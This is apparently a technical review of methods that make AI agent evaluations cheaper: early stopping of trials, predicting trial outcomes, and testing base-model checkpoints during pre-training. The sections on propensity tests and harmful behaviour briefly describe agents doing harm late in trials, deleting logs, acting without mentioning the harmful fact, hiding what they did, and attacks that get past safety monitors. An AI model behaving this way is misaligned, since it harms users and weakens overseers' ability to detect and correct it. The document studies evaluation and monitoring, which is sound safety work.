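Using the results to decide when to stop can make an estimate less reliable. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 5%. By the simple formula, the interval reaches the target width after about 220 trials if the model has by chance passed only 3% of them, but after about 490 if it has passed 7%. An estimate that is too low is therefore followed by fewer trials that could correct it, so the test tends to underestimate the model's pass rate.

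Pilditch's defence is that the reason for stopping doesn't affect a credible interval, which depends only on the data and the prior assumptions. This is correct as a statement about Bayesian probability, but repeated checking does affect how often the intervals miss the true value, which also matters to someone testing hundreds of checkpoints. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval's guarantee holds only if the number of trials is fixed in advance. Their alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% probability that every one contains the true value, so the evaluator may stop at any point. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that play games with hidden information.

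Pilditch's simulations also revealed a larger problem, unrelated to stopping. His 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. He attributes this mainly to the limited sample size, but the simulation's set-up suggests a more specific cause. The "true value" was the average over an unlimited population of items, while the intervals accounted only for random variation in results on the items tested. In this simulation, the choice of items added an equal amount of variance. A 94% interval that omits half the variance should contain the true value about 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found.

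The interval is therefore suitable for statements about a particular benchmark but too narrow for statements about a skill such as hacking in general. *CELEUS* (2026), a method that also stops when an interval is narrow enough, adds a separate allowance for the choice of items. With 200 items and a typical setting, this allowance alone is about 10 percentage points either way, and repeating the items does not reduce it. The method reached its target precision while grading 54–62% fewer samples than its competitors. But the model must first answer every item, so the method would save little on agentic tests, where running the trials is usually the main expense.

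### The safeguard for rare successes

Early stopping is riskiest when a model almost always fails, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to be narrower than 0.01 instead of 0.05. By the simple formula, which is only a rough guide at such low rates, this raises the number of trials needed at a 1% pass rate from about 75 to about 1,900.

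None of the nine main tests triggered the safeguard, because the lowest pass rate was 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data in which the model passed 0.65% of its trials. Without the safeguard, the test stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the actual rate. With it, the test ran for 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. Multiplying the width by 10 or 50 used most of the 2,000 trials but barely improved the estimate.

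However, Pilditch set the safeguard to apply below an estimated rate of 10% instead of the default 1%. When the unprotected test stopped, its estimate was 2.7%, probably because the prior assumptions give more weight to mid-range rates and so raise early estimates. If optstop compares this estimate with the threshold, the default safeguard would not have applied, and the test would still have stopped after 120 trials. Evaluators looking for rare successes should raise the threshold, as Pilditch did.

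Evaluators should also check which outcome is scored as a success. Many safety tests count good behaviour as a success, so a model that misbehaves in one trial out of 200 has a success rate of 99.5%. The safeguard applies only to low scores, so it would have no effect here unless the evaluator scored the misbehaviour as 1. The software also never estimates an item's success rate below 0.25%, so it is unsuitable for behaviour much rarer than that, which needs far more trials anyway.

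### What would be left to save on agentic tests

Optstop's saving of 57–97% depends on how many trials the evaluator had planned. One test of scientific knowledge stopped at trial 247 whether the plan was 250 trials or 500, so the saving was either 1% or 51%. In a smaller design with 100 items and five trials each, optstop saved 46% and 52% on two pass-or-fail benchmarks.

Agentic tests usually run even fewer trials. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks with five trials each, or 445 trials in total. If its tasks varied in difficulty as much as those of GPQA Diamond, a model with a 50% pass rate would need around 815 trials to reach a width of 0.05, so optstop would save nothing. With a target width of 0.10, the test could stop after about 200 trials, less than half the planned number, but the score would be uncertain by five percentage points either way.

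Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, provide data for a better estimate. They ran each question of GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that require tools, 64 times and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between questions. The rest of the variance is luck within questions, and repetition can average out only that part. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-5 with web search was right 44% of the time, with an intraclass correlation of 0.63. Reaching a width of 0.05 would therefore take about 690 trials, or 26 per question. For GPT-4o, which was right only 7% of the time, it would take about 320 trials. An evaluator who planned five trials per question would never stop early with either model.

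Mustahsan and colleagues also show that, for a fixed number of trials, it is usually better to run more tasks than to repeat each task more often. If tasks differ in difficulty five times as much as results vary within a task, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. optstop is therefore most useful when the evaluator has to run a small benchmark many times and can't add tasks to it. AISI adds that skipping even a few trials is worthwhile when each one is long and expensive.

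Scoring partial progress could also help, since the tests with continuous scores needed by far the fewest trials. In a hacking test, for example, the score could be the share of an attack's steps the model completed. But a precise estimate of average progress wouldn't show how often the model completes the whole attack, which a danger threshold may be based on.

The default precision is too coarse to compare neighbouring checkpoints in a training run. If each score is uncertain by 2.5 points either way, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 3.5 points, so detecting a two-point rise would take several times as many trials.

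### Replaying old runs before stopping new ones

Before relying on optstop, evaluators can replay the records of a finished evaluation through it, which uses no tokens, and check whether the early estimate would have matched the full one. They can then use shadow mode, in which a new evaluation runs to the end while optstop records where it would have stopped. This uses as many tokens as an ordinary evaluation, so they save tokens only once they switch to live stopping. Pilditch has not published a replay of agentic tests, but anyone with records of repeated agent trials could do one.

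Live stopping saves slightly less than a replay suggests, because some trials are already running when optstop decides to stop. The test of scientific knowledge that would have stopped at trial 247 in shadow mode ended at 259. Twelve extra answers cost very little, but twelve extra agentic trials could cost hundreds of dollars. An evaluator who runs hundreds in parallel to save time may have started most of them before the first result arrives. According to Inspect's *Early Stopping* documentation, the evaluation log lists every skipped trial, so an outside reviewer can see which tasks the model never attempted.

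## EarlyEval: ending a trial once its outcome is predictable

Optstop runs fewer trials but runs each one to the end. Shi and colleagues developed EarlyEval, which shortens the trials themselves through what they call early outcome prediction. A small program monitors each trial, ends it as soon as the result seems clear, and records the predicted result as the score. Evaluators can combine this with methods that select fewer tasks, and they can still run all the trials in parallel because the decision to stop a trial depends only on that trial.

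In the slash-bug trial, an observer who knew the right solution could have recorded a success at step 23 of 45, as soon as the agent made its one-line fix. There would have been a small risk of error, since the agent could still have broken the code again in the remaining steps.

### Why the last steps cost the most

Stopping at step 23 saves 22 of the 45 steps, or 49%, but it saves a larger share of the input tokens. Suppose each step adds one unit of text to the conversation and the model rereads the whole conversation every time. A trial of T steps then reads

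1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1) / 2

units. This is 1,035 units for 45 steps and 276 for 23, a saving of 73%. Doubling the length of a trial roughly quadruples its input. The growth is slower if the scaffold trims old text from the conversation.

Prompt caching reduces the money saved, because the model's provider stores text that the model has already read and charges less for reading it again. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal price, the full trial's input costs the same as 144 units at full price, and the shortened trial's input costs the same as 48. The evaluator still saves 66%, but the bill is much smaller, so the saving is the price of 96 units instead of 759. If rereading were free, the saving would fall to 49%, the same as the saving in steps.

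### Learning from old trials

EarlyEval has no human observer. It learns what success and failure look like from earlier agents' trials on the same benchmark:

1. Collect finished trials with their results, leaving out those shorter than 10 steps.
2. Cut each trial into prefixes, which are the trial as it stood after each step. A 45-step trial gives 46 prefixes, including one with only the task description. Label every prefix with the trial's final result, and weight the prefixes so that long trials don't count for more than short ones.
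3. Describe each prefix with 517 numbers, or features.
4. Train one classifier to predict success from these features and another to predict failure.
5. Calibrate the classifiers on trials kept out of training, so that a score of 0.95 means about a 95% chance of being right.
6. Run both classifiers after every step of a new agent's trial. End the trial when either probability reaches its threshold.

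The features fall into three groups. The 115 behavioural features include the number of edits so far, the steps since the last edit, repeated actions, and whether any tests have passed. The 320 textual features summarise the words in the task, the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The other 82 compare the trial with a reference solution, for example by counting how many of the solution's changed files the agent has already opened or edited.

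The classifiers use LightGBM, a standard program that builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the previous ones. They need less than a millisecond per step on an ordinary processor. Calibration then adjusts the raw score ŝ with the formula

p = σ(a × log(ŝ / (1 − ŝ)) + b)

where σ is the function from the IRT model and a and b are fitted numbers. If a is 0.64 and b is 0, for example, an overconfident raw score of 0.99 becomes a probability of 0.95.

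Shi and colleagues use two classifiers so that a trial can continue when neither is confident. A single classifier with a high and a low threshold would also allow this. The second classifier probably adds little, since both learn from the same features with opposite labels.

EarlyEval checks after every step and stops at the first prefix that crosses the threshold, so a long trial has many chances to cross it by luck. The calibration doesn't account for this because it applies to a typical prefix. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a similar method, addresses the problem by setting the threshold according to the highest failure score that each successful trial reached.

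### Results on three benchmarks

Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 trials from SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that require many different tools. They held out one agent at a time, trained the classifiers on the other agents' trials, and worked out where EarlyEval would have stopped the held-out agent's trials. On Terminal-Bench they also ran two stricter tests. One excluded all trials with the held-out agent's model from training, and the other excluded all trials with its scaffold.

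The table shows the EarlyEval settings used for ranking agents. The shift is the average absolute change in an agent's success rate, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Agents | Threshold | Classifiers | Trials ended early | Predictions correct | Steps saved | Shift | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 0.95 | Both | 35% | 95% | 26% | 1.1 | 0.991 |
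| Terminal-Bench, new model | 37 | 0.90 | Failure only | 19% | 89% | 25% | 2.0 | 0.959 |
| Terminal-Bench, new scaffold | 37 | 0.85 | Failure only | 11% | 92% | 13% | 0.9 | 0.994 |
| Toolathlon | 22 | 0.90 | Failure only | 28% | 97% | 23% | 0.9 | 0.994 |

The rank correlation for Toolathlon may be a copying error. The correlation and the reported share of agents that kept their exact rank (70%) are both identical to the figures for Terminal-Bench with a new scaffold, and a 70% share isn't possible with 22 agents.

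Input tokens fell by 33% on SWE-bench Verified and 44% on Toolathlon, more than steps did, as we would expect if the last steps use the most input tokens. Failing trials seem to be unusually long. On SWE-bench Verified the failure classifier ended 14% of the trials but saved 15% of all steps, which is possible only if those trials were longer than average.

Lowering the threshold saves more steps but distorts the results more. At a threshold of 0.75 on SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval saved 63% of the steps and shifted results by an average of 4.1 points. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions of an agent during development, and full runs for any score a developer publishes.

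Predicting success was much harder than predicting failure. On SWE-bench Verified, 94% of success predictions were correct, but only 69% were on Terminal-Bench with a new scaffold, at the threshold in the table. On Toolathlon, the success classifier never reached its threshold.

EarlyEval depended surprisingly little on the reference solution. Without it, the saving on SWE-bench Verified fell only from 26.0% to 24.7% of steps, and accuracy from 95.0% to 93.9%. Removing the behavioural features cut the saving to 16.4%. Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon publish no reference solutions, so the results there did not depend on them. EarlyEval therefore seems to work mostly by recognising how successful and failing agents behave, rather than by recognising a correct fix, as the observer of the slash bug would.

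### New agents and new tasks

An average shift of one or two points can hide larger errors for particular agents. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested the version without reference solutions on ten agents' SWE-bench Verified trials. For most agents, the predictions were about as accurate as their stated confidence implied, with two persistent exceptions. At a threshold of 95%, only 78% of the success predictions for GPT-5-mini were correct. Failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 were correct about 11 percentage points less often than their stated confidence implied. Cao could not confirm either problem on Terminal-Bench, where the classifiers made no success predictions for GPT-5-mini and too few failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 to tell.

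Wrong failure predictions also tended to be more common for agents that succeeded more often, with a rank correlation of 0.51 after Cao excluded an agent whose records contained no failures. Nine agents are too few to prove a trend, but one is plausible because a classifier trained on weaker agents may predict failure during a difficult stretch from which a stronger agent would recover.

Although the agent being tested was held out, EarlyEval's classifiers had seen other agents attempt every task in the test, so they could partly have learned which tasks are hard. Liang and colleagues give better evidence about new tasks. They trained small language models on 4,867 coding tasks, none of which appeared in the tests, to predict failure from an agent's last three steps. On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna, their method stopped only 5% of the failing trials and cut the cost per solved task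 by 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it stopped none. The method differs from EarlyEval in other ways too, so new tasks may not be the only reason for the weak results.

Savings were larger on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks. The method saved 24% per solved task with GPT-5.6 Luna and 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But with GPT-5.6 Luna it stopped 28% of the trials that would have succeeded. Scoring those trials as failures would have lowered the reported success rate from 68% to 49%. The savings are probably somewhat overstated, because Liang and colleagues counted cached input at full price.

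Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, predict the outcome of a trial on a new task from only a few finished trials of that task, typically four successes and four failures. On a customer-service benchmark, their method ended 45% of trials early with 84% accuracy and saved 20% of the steps. But on a benchmark absent from its training, it did no better than an untrained version. They also left out tasks that an agent always passed or always failed, since the method needs examples of both results.

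These requirements are hard to meet for a new safety test. It has no past trials, and if it covers a skill that models don't yet have, the first trials will all be failures. A classifier trained on them could learn to always predict failure, and so end the trials of the first model that could solve the task before it succeeds. Shi and colleagues say that EarlyEval is for repeated tests on an established benchmark, not for the first use of a new one.

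None of these studies used checkpoints from pre-training. Trials of some early checkpoints might be easy to cut short, because an agent that repeats one failed command fifty times is easy to recognise. A simple rule that ends a trial when the agent keeps repeating itself might then save nearly as much as a trained classifier, and would need no past trials to learn from.

### Missed successes in capability tests

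EarlyEval predicts whether an agent will succeed at its task, which is the outcome that matters in a test of dangerous capability. But when an evaluator uses only the failure classifier, every error counts a success as a failure and makes the model look less capable. On Toolathlon, the classifier ended 27.6% of trials and was wrong about 3.4% of those, which lowered the average success rate by 0.9 points. The best agents lost more because they had more successes that could be miscounted. The top three on Toolathlon lost between 1.2 and 2.2 points, and one of the top three on Terminal-Bench lost 4.6 points in the test with a new model.

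Using only the success classifier would be more cautious, since its errors exaggerate the danger. But it is the less reliable of the two classifiers, and it would save almost nothing on a test that models nearly always fail.

A reasonable compromise is to pick a random fifth of the trials that the failure classifier would stop and run them to the end. This gives up about a fifth of the savings, but it lets the evaluator estimate how often the classifier is wrong about this particular model and correct the score accordingly. If any of these trials ends in a dangerous success, the evaluator should probably rerun all the stopped trials in full.

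### Harm after the outcome is clear

EarlyEval is a poor fit for propensity tests, because whether an agent completes its task is weak evidence of whether it does something harmful along the way. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with files and tools, found 818 unsafe trials in which the finished work showed no sign of the unsafe behaviour. The agent completed the task in 810 of them.

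An agent can also do harm late in a trial. If EarlyEval had stopped the slash-bug trial at step 23, the evaluator would not have seen the next 22 steps, in which a badly behaved agent might have deleted its logs or tried a stray password. *ATBench* (2026) includes a case in which an agent sets up a group identifier during a harmless support job and much later uses it to remove something without asking for confirmation.

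The agent's own text may not warn of harm either. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where a final confirming click causes the harm. When the models ran without written reasoning, the agent didn't mention the fact that made the action harmful before that click in 98.8% of the harmful trials. A classifier that reads the agent's text would have had almost no evidence from which to predict the harm.

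Experiments with safety monitors confirm that harm is harder to predict early in a trial. In *JANUS* (2026), 28% of attacks on the agent succeeded when the monitor had only the first quarter of each trial, compared with 7% when it had the whole trial.

### Stopping on harmful behaviour

An evaluator could instead end a trial when the agent does something harmful. The closest study is *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from EarlyEval's. Before a trial starts, a language model drafts a list of hazardous actions for the task, such as an unauthorised transfer or an irreversible deletion. The software ends the trial if the agent attempts one of them, is working badly or has stopped making progress.

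In replays of recorded trials on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday tool use, this saved 17.7% of the steps, with 12.3 percentage points coming from hazardous actions. On SWE-bench Pro it saved 8.4%, mostly from agents that had stopped making progress. The total cost may not have fallen on ToolSandbox, because DynSTEER also called a judge model about once every five agent steps. The drafted lists missed about a quarter of the hazards that experts had identified.

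DynSTEER detects a harmful action when the agent attempts it, whereas EarlyEval predicts a result before it happens. Other researchers have worked on predicting harm, but their aim was to protect users. *PASTABench* (2026), for instance, credits a monitor only if it interrupts the agent before the harmful step and identifies the type of risk. A brief search found no work that uses such predictions to make a safety evaluation cheaper.

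Predicted harm would be a doubtful substitute for observed harm. In *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a monitor's score crossed the alarm threshold on the user's request alone, before the agent had acted. The same warning signs appeared in trials where the agent went on to refuse. An evaluation that ended those trials because of the warning signs would count a well-behaved model as harmful.

Stopping at the harmful action avoids this error. *StepSafe* (2026) helps identify that point by labeling the first action that shows harmful intent, the first that is unsafe, and the first that does the damage. Once the agent has taken an unsafe action, the evaluator knows that the model misbehaved, whatever happens next. The evaluator would still need the rest of the trial to learn how far the model would go and whether it would try to hide what it did.

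Stopping a trial at a harmful action would usually save little, because a trial without one has to run to the end before anyone can call it harmless. If a model misbehaves in 2% of its trials, halfway through on average, stopping early saves about 1% of the steps.

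## ASAP: running agent tasks on base models during pre-training

The savings described so far depend on a model that can at least attempt the task, and most base models can't. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified with an ordinary scaffold. Five of them solved nothing, including the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which solves 80.6% of the tasks after post-training. The sixth, Qwen 3.5 35B, solved 20.2%, but three of the other five overtake it after post-training.

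An ordinary scaffold sends its instructions as a conversation and requires tool calls in an exact format. A base model may continue the task description instead of starting work, or write a tool call that the scaffold can't parse. Fluid Benchmarking avoids this problem by asking base models short questions, but the answers don't show how a model behaves as an agent.

A developer could fine-tune every checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, but this takes a lot of extra training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) used "short" fine-tuning runs of 33 billion tokens each for such comparisons. At that length, fine-tuning nine checkpoints would take about 300 billion tokens. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the score depends on the fine-tuning data as well as on the checkpoint.

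*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), which adapts the scaffold to the model without changing the model.

### A work log for the model to continue

ASAP presents the task as an unfinished work log. Each step has a heading, free-form reasoning, and a command between a pair of tags. The model writes until it produces the closing command tag. The scaffold then runs the command as usual and puts the result between another pair of tags. This repeats for at most 30 steps. Base models have seen many documents and command-line logs of this kind during pre-training.

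The format strongly affects how many tasks a base model solves. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with three trials each, Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% in this format but only 4% when it had to write every step in JSON. MiMo-V2.5, another open base model, solved 42% and 15%, respectively.

The log starts with three steps from a trajectory that a finished model (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7) produced on the same task. Every base model gets the same opening. It shows how the log works but also gives some help, because the finished model may already have listed the project's files and opened a few likely ones. Qin and colleagues checked that the openings did not reveal the solution. They stopped at three steps because some longer openings contained parts of the correct fix.

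With no opening steps, Qwen3.5-35B solved 24% of the 100 tasks and MiMo-V2.5 solved 28%. With three opening steps, they solved 33% and 42%, so MiMo-V2.5's lead grew from 4 to 9 points. The opening therefore affects the measured gap between two models, although their order stayed the same here. Its exact wording seems to matter less, since using openings from a different model changed the scores by at most 3 points.

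The last change deals with two ways base models get stuck. If the model submits its work before editing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission once and adds a hint to edit something first. If the model keeps repeating a command, the scaffold skips the command once and suggests a different approach. A second failure of the same kind ends the trial.

### Six base models

Qin and colleagues tested six open base models, with eight trials per task. They ran SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and also used Terminal-Bench 2.1 and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require search. The table shows the percentage of trials that succeeded.

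| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 33.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Gemma4-26B | 7.1 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 14.6 |

ASAP clearly separates strong base models from weak ones, which the ordinary scaffold could not do. The two scaffolds rank the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but a model's score can change a lot between them. Qwen3.5-9B gained 11 points just from switching to OpenHands.

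Base models are also unreliable. Using SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B solved 24% of the tasks at least once in eight trials, but solved none in all eight. MiMo-V2.5 solved 59% at least once and 16% every time. A single trial per task would miss many tasks that a base model can occasionally solve.

### Nine checkpoints of one training run

Qin and colleagues then used ASAP on their own 30-billion-parameter model during its five stages of pre-training. They tested checkpoints two thirds of the way through each of the first four stages and at the end of every stage. With one attempt per task, the model solved 10.15% of SWE-bench Verified at the end of stage 2, 27.30% after stage 3, 29.95% after stage 4 and 30.65% after stage 5.

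The trajectories show that the model learned to write valid commands more reliably during stage 2, when the developers added questions, answers and instructions to the training data. Valid commands rose from 80% to 97% of its tool calls, but only 36% of its trials produced a change that the scaffold could apply to the code. After stage 3, 64% did, and 43% of the changes that could be applied fixed the fault, up from 28%.

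Stage 3 was the first stage to train on agent trajectories, and it also extended the context length (how much text the model can handle at once) from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Either change could explain the jump. The stage 2 checkpoint was also at a disadvantage in the comparison because the logs were longer than any text it had trained on.

Experiments by Singhal and colleagues suggest that trajectories in the training data help, but perhaps by less than the jump implies. They studied mid-training, an extra stage between pre-training and post-training. They trained one model on a data mix with trajectories and another on a mix without them, both with the same long context. After identical fine-tuning, the model trained with trajectories solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified and the other solved 60.5%. The 17-point jump came from a different model, so it isn't directly comparable with this 3-point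 difference. Still, much of the jump may be a readiness to act that fine-tuning would have supplied anyway.

The next table compares ASAP with the average of a large set of conventional benchmarks in knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. It shows how many points each measure gained over the last third of a stage.

| Stage | Context length | Agent trajectories in training | ASAP | Conventional benchmarks |
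|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | No | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 8,000 | No | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3 | 32,000 | Yes | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 128,000 | Yes | +1.10 | −0.13 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that ASAP is far more sensitive to progress in acting. This is probably right for stages 1 and 3, but the smaller gains may be due to chance. A model that solves a task with probability θ solves it at least once in two trials with probability 2θ − θ². This exceeds θ by θ(1 − θ), the variance of a single trial, so the average variance across tasks is the two-trial success rate minus the one-trial rate. For Qwen3.5-35B, whose score is close to those of the later checkpoints, this is 0.428 − 0.342 = 0.086. With 500 tasks and eight trials each, the standard error is √(0.086 / 4,000), or about 0.5 points, for one score and about 0.7 points for the difference between two. The 1.10-point gain in stage 4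 and the 0.70-point difference between stages 4 and 5 are both within two standard errors of zero. A similar calculation for a weaker model gives the same result for stage 2.

ASAP makes it possible to run agentic tests on base models, but it doesn't make them cheap. Eight trials on each of 500 tasks at nine checkpoints come to 36,000 trials, far more than in Kapoor and Stroebl's entire leaderboard. One trial per task would have been enough to detect the jump in stage 3, since the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints would be about 2 points.

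### Questions made from trajectories

A cheaper approach is to turn agent tasks into questions that a base model can answer directly. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) did this a year before ASAP and shares several of its researchers. They took successful trajectories from agents or people, showed the model the first part, and asked for the next step. For the slash bug, a question might show the trial up to step 22 and have the model choose between the plan for step 23 and plans from later steps. The model writes out short answers, such as a single command. In other questions, it has to find the faulty code or choose the patch that works.

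APTBench has 3,727 questions about software and 2,255 about web research. Yu and colleagues tested ten base models on it and compared the results with the scores of the post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation was 0.88 for the software questions and 0.90 for the research questions. Surprisingly, the research questions predicted SWE-bench Verified scores at least as well as the software questions did.

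Yu and colleagues also checked 1,682 of the software questions, mostly by automated review, and judged 43% of them invalid because the official answer was wrong or wasn't the only correct one. In one question, two options had the same text but only one counted as correct. Of the questions on handling errors, 90% were invalid, yet scores on them had a rank correlation of 0.77 with later performance. APTBench may therefore be measuring general ability, which is enough to rank ten very different models. It would be less useful for testing whether a checkpoint has learned a particular skill.

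### Predicting agent scores from ordinary questions

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) move even further from the original tasks in *PACE*. From 19 conventional benchmarks, they pick the 100 questions that best predict models' scores on an agent benchmark. They prefer questions that rank models in much the same order as the agent benchmark does, and questions that capture the main differences between models across the whole pool. A linear formula then converts a new model's answers into a predicted agent score.

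PACE was tested on 14 finished models and four agent benchmarks, with each model's scores predicted from the other 13. The average error was 3.8 points and the average rank correlation was 0.81. PACE's 100 questions cost at most $12 to run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $595 for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

On SWE-bench Verified itself, the error was only 2.1 points, but the rank correlation was 0.67. The error was small mainly because the 14 models have similar scores. The ordinary correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.61, so the predictions explain at most 37% of the variance in the models' scores (0.61² = 0.37).

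The choice of questions is another reason for caution. SWE-bench Verified consists of programming tasks described in text, but of the 100 questions PACE picked for it, 65 involve images and only 7 involve writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models already handle the coding questions, so those questions no longer distinguish between models. PACE therefore relies on a correlation between skills, which may not hold during training. A checkpoint trained on more images could appear better at programming even if its coding had not improved.

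Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to monitor checkpoints, but none of their 14 models was a base model. They warn that PACE's errors may grow when a new model differs from the ones used for calibration, as a partly trained base model would.

### The likelihood of the decisive step

Yu and colleagues' main proposal doesn't require the base model to write anything. They take a successful trajectory from a strong agent and find the decisive step, the first one after which the code passes its tests. For the slash bug, this would be the one-line change at step 23. They then measure how probable the base model finds that step, given everything before it:

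bits per byte = −Σ log₂ pⱼ / B

Here pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j of the step, and B is the length of the step in bytes. Lower values are better. For example, a 200-byte step at 0.100 bits per byte takes 20 bits, so the model gives it a probability of about one in a million. At 0.149 bits per byte, the probability is about one in 900 million. Two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models averaged 0.100 and 0.149 bits per byte, and the one with the lower average scored 22 points higher on SWE-bench Verified after post-training.

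Across the ten base models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.96 with SWE-bench Verified scores after post-training when the trajectories came from another benchmark, DeepSWE. The correlation was 0.92 when the trajectories came from SWE-bench Verified itself, and also 0.92 when Yu and colleagues scored every step of the DeepSWE trajectories instead of only the decisive one. HumanEval, a popular set of short programming problems, had a correlation of −0.39.

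The likelihood measure also takes little compute. Finding the decisive steps requires many test runs, but evaluators do this only once and can then score any number of checkpoints. However, ten models are too few to show that the measure beats APTBench. By a standard approximation, its correlation of 0.96 is compatible with a true value between about 0.85 and 0.99, and APTBench's correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value between about 0.56 and 0.97.

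A more basic weakness of likelihood is that it can be high for text that only looks right. One wrong character can break a fix while barely changing its probability, and a model may assign a step a higher probability because it has learned the style of the agent that wrote it. Yu and colleagues therefore added a multiple-choice test, in which the base model picks the working fix from among similar ones that fail. They also had base models take over at the decisive step and try to finish the task. This resembles ASAP, except that another agent has done all the work up to that point. With 16 attempts per task, scores on this takeover test had a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 with the post-trained scores.

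Live trials carry practical risks that likelihood scoring mostly avoids. One model in Yu and colleagues' tests scored 0% because an overloaded server returned empty replies, which the software recorded as ordinary failures. The model scored 35% when they reran it. In a test of dangerous skills, an error like this could make a capable model look harmless.

### Different models and versions of the same model

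Singhal and colleagues, another NVIDIA team with several of the same researchers, had less success with these measures. They hoped to choose the data and settings for mid-training without fine-tuning the model that each option produced. They tracked four measures on the base model: the likelihood of decisive steps, the likelihood of code in whole repositories, a code-completion test, and LoCoDiff, in which the model reconstructs a file from its history of changes.

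All four measures improved during mid-training, but they did not follow the post-trained results closely enough to guide decisions. Between 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, the share of files the model reconstructed exactly rose from 21.5% to 26.8%, and the decisive steps became slightly more probable. Meanwhile, the fine-tuned model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 64.1% to 64.5%, while its score on a version with more programming languages rose from 57.4% to 62.8%. Training can also target a measure directly. A model whose training data was half file changes could reconstruct 29.8% of the files after just 10 billion tokens, more than the main model did after 500 billion.

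This is consistent with the high correlations that Yu and colleagues found. Their ten models came from several companies and had post-trained scores between 39% and 81%, so even a rough measure could put most of them in order. Singhal and colleagues compared versions of the same model, whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by less than 4 points. Scores for the larger of their two models varied by about 1 point between runs. No measure could reliably order versions that close together, and checkpoints from one training run will often be just as close.

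Singhal and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each candidate with a fixed recipe, but this was an imperfect guide to results after full fine-tuning. For their larger model, mid-training raised the multilingual benchmark score by 1.5 points after short fine-tuning but lowered it by 1.1 points after full fine-tuning. These are single comparisons, and differences of that size may be noise.

They did not try ASAP, so their results don't show whether it would have done better. Qin and colleagues provide some evidence in its favour. They fine-tuned four of their six base models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them again on SWE-bench Verified:

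| Model | Base model with ASAP | After light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemma4-26B | 7.1% | 18.7% |

The order stayed the same after fine-tuning, but Qin and colleagues call this only a consistency check. For three of the neighbouring pairs, the order could either hardly change or easily change, because the top two models are far ahead of the rest and the bottom two are almost tied. The two weakest models gained 11 or 12 points from fine-tuning, while the two strongest gained about 3. ASAP therefore seems to partly measure how ready a model is to act, which a little fine-tuning can change. Nobody fine-tuned the nine checkpoints this way, so it is unknown whether their order would stay the same.

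### From programming to dangerous skills

All these methods measure capability, and none of the tasks was dangerous. ASAP could probably run hacking tasks, since it already works with Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. But each task needs opening steps, which a person might have to write because a finished model may refuse to begin an attack. The likelihood method needs a complete successful trajectory, so if no model has solved a dangerous task yet, a human expert would have to solve it first.

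A developer could reasonably use such a test to notice a large jump, like the one in stage 3, and start preparing safeguards. It would be much riskier to infer from a low score that the finished model will stay below a danger threshold. When the base models were tested with ASAP, MiMo-V2.5 was only 3.5 points ahead of Qwen3.5-35B. After each company's own post-training, and with the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold, MiMo-V2.5 solved 74.0% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-35B solved 49.4%, a gap of almost 25 points. Giving the base models more attempts doesn't produce a safe upper limit either. As a base model, MiMo-V2.5 solved 59% of the tasks at least once in eight trials, well below the 74.0% it later solved in one.

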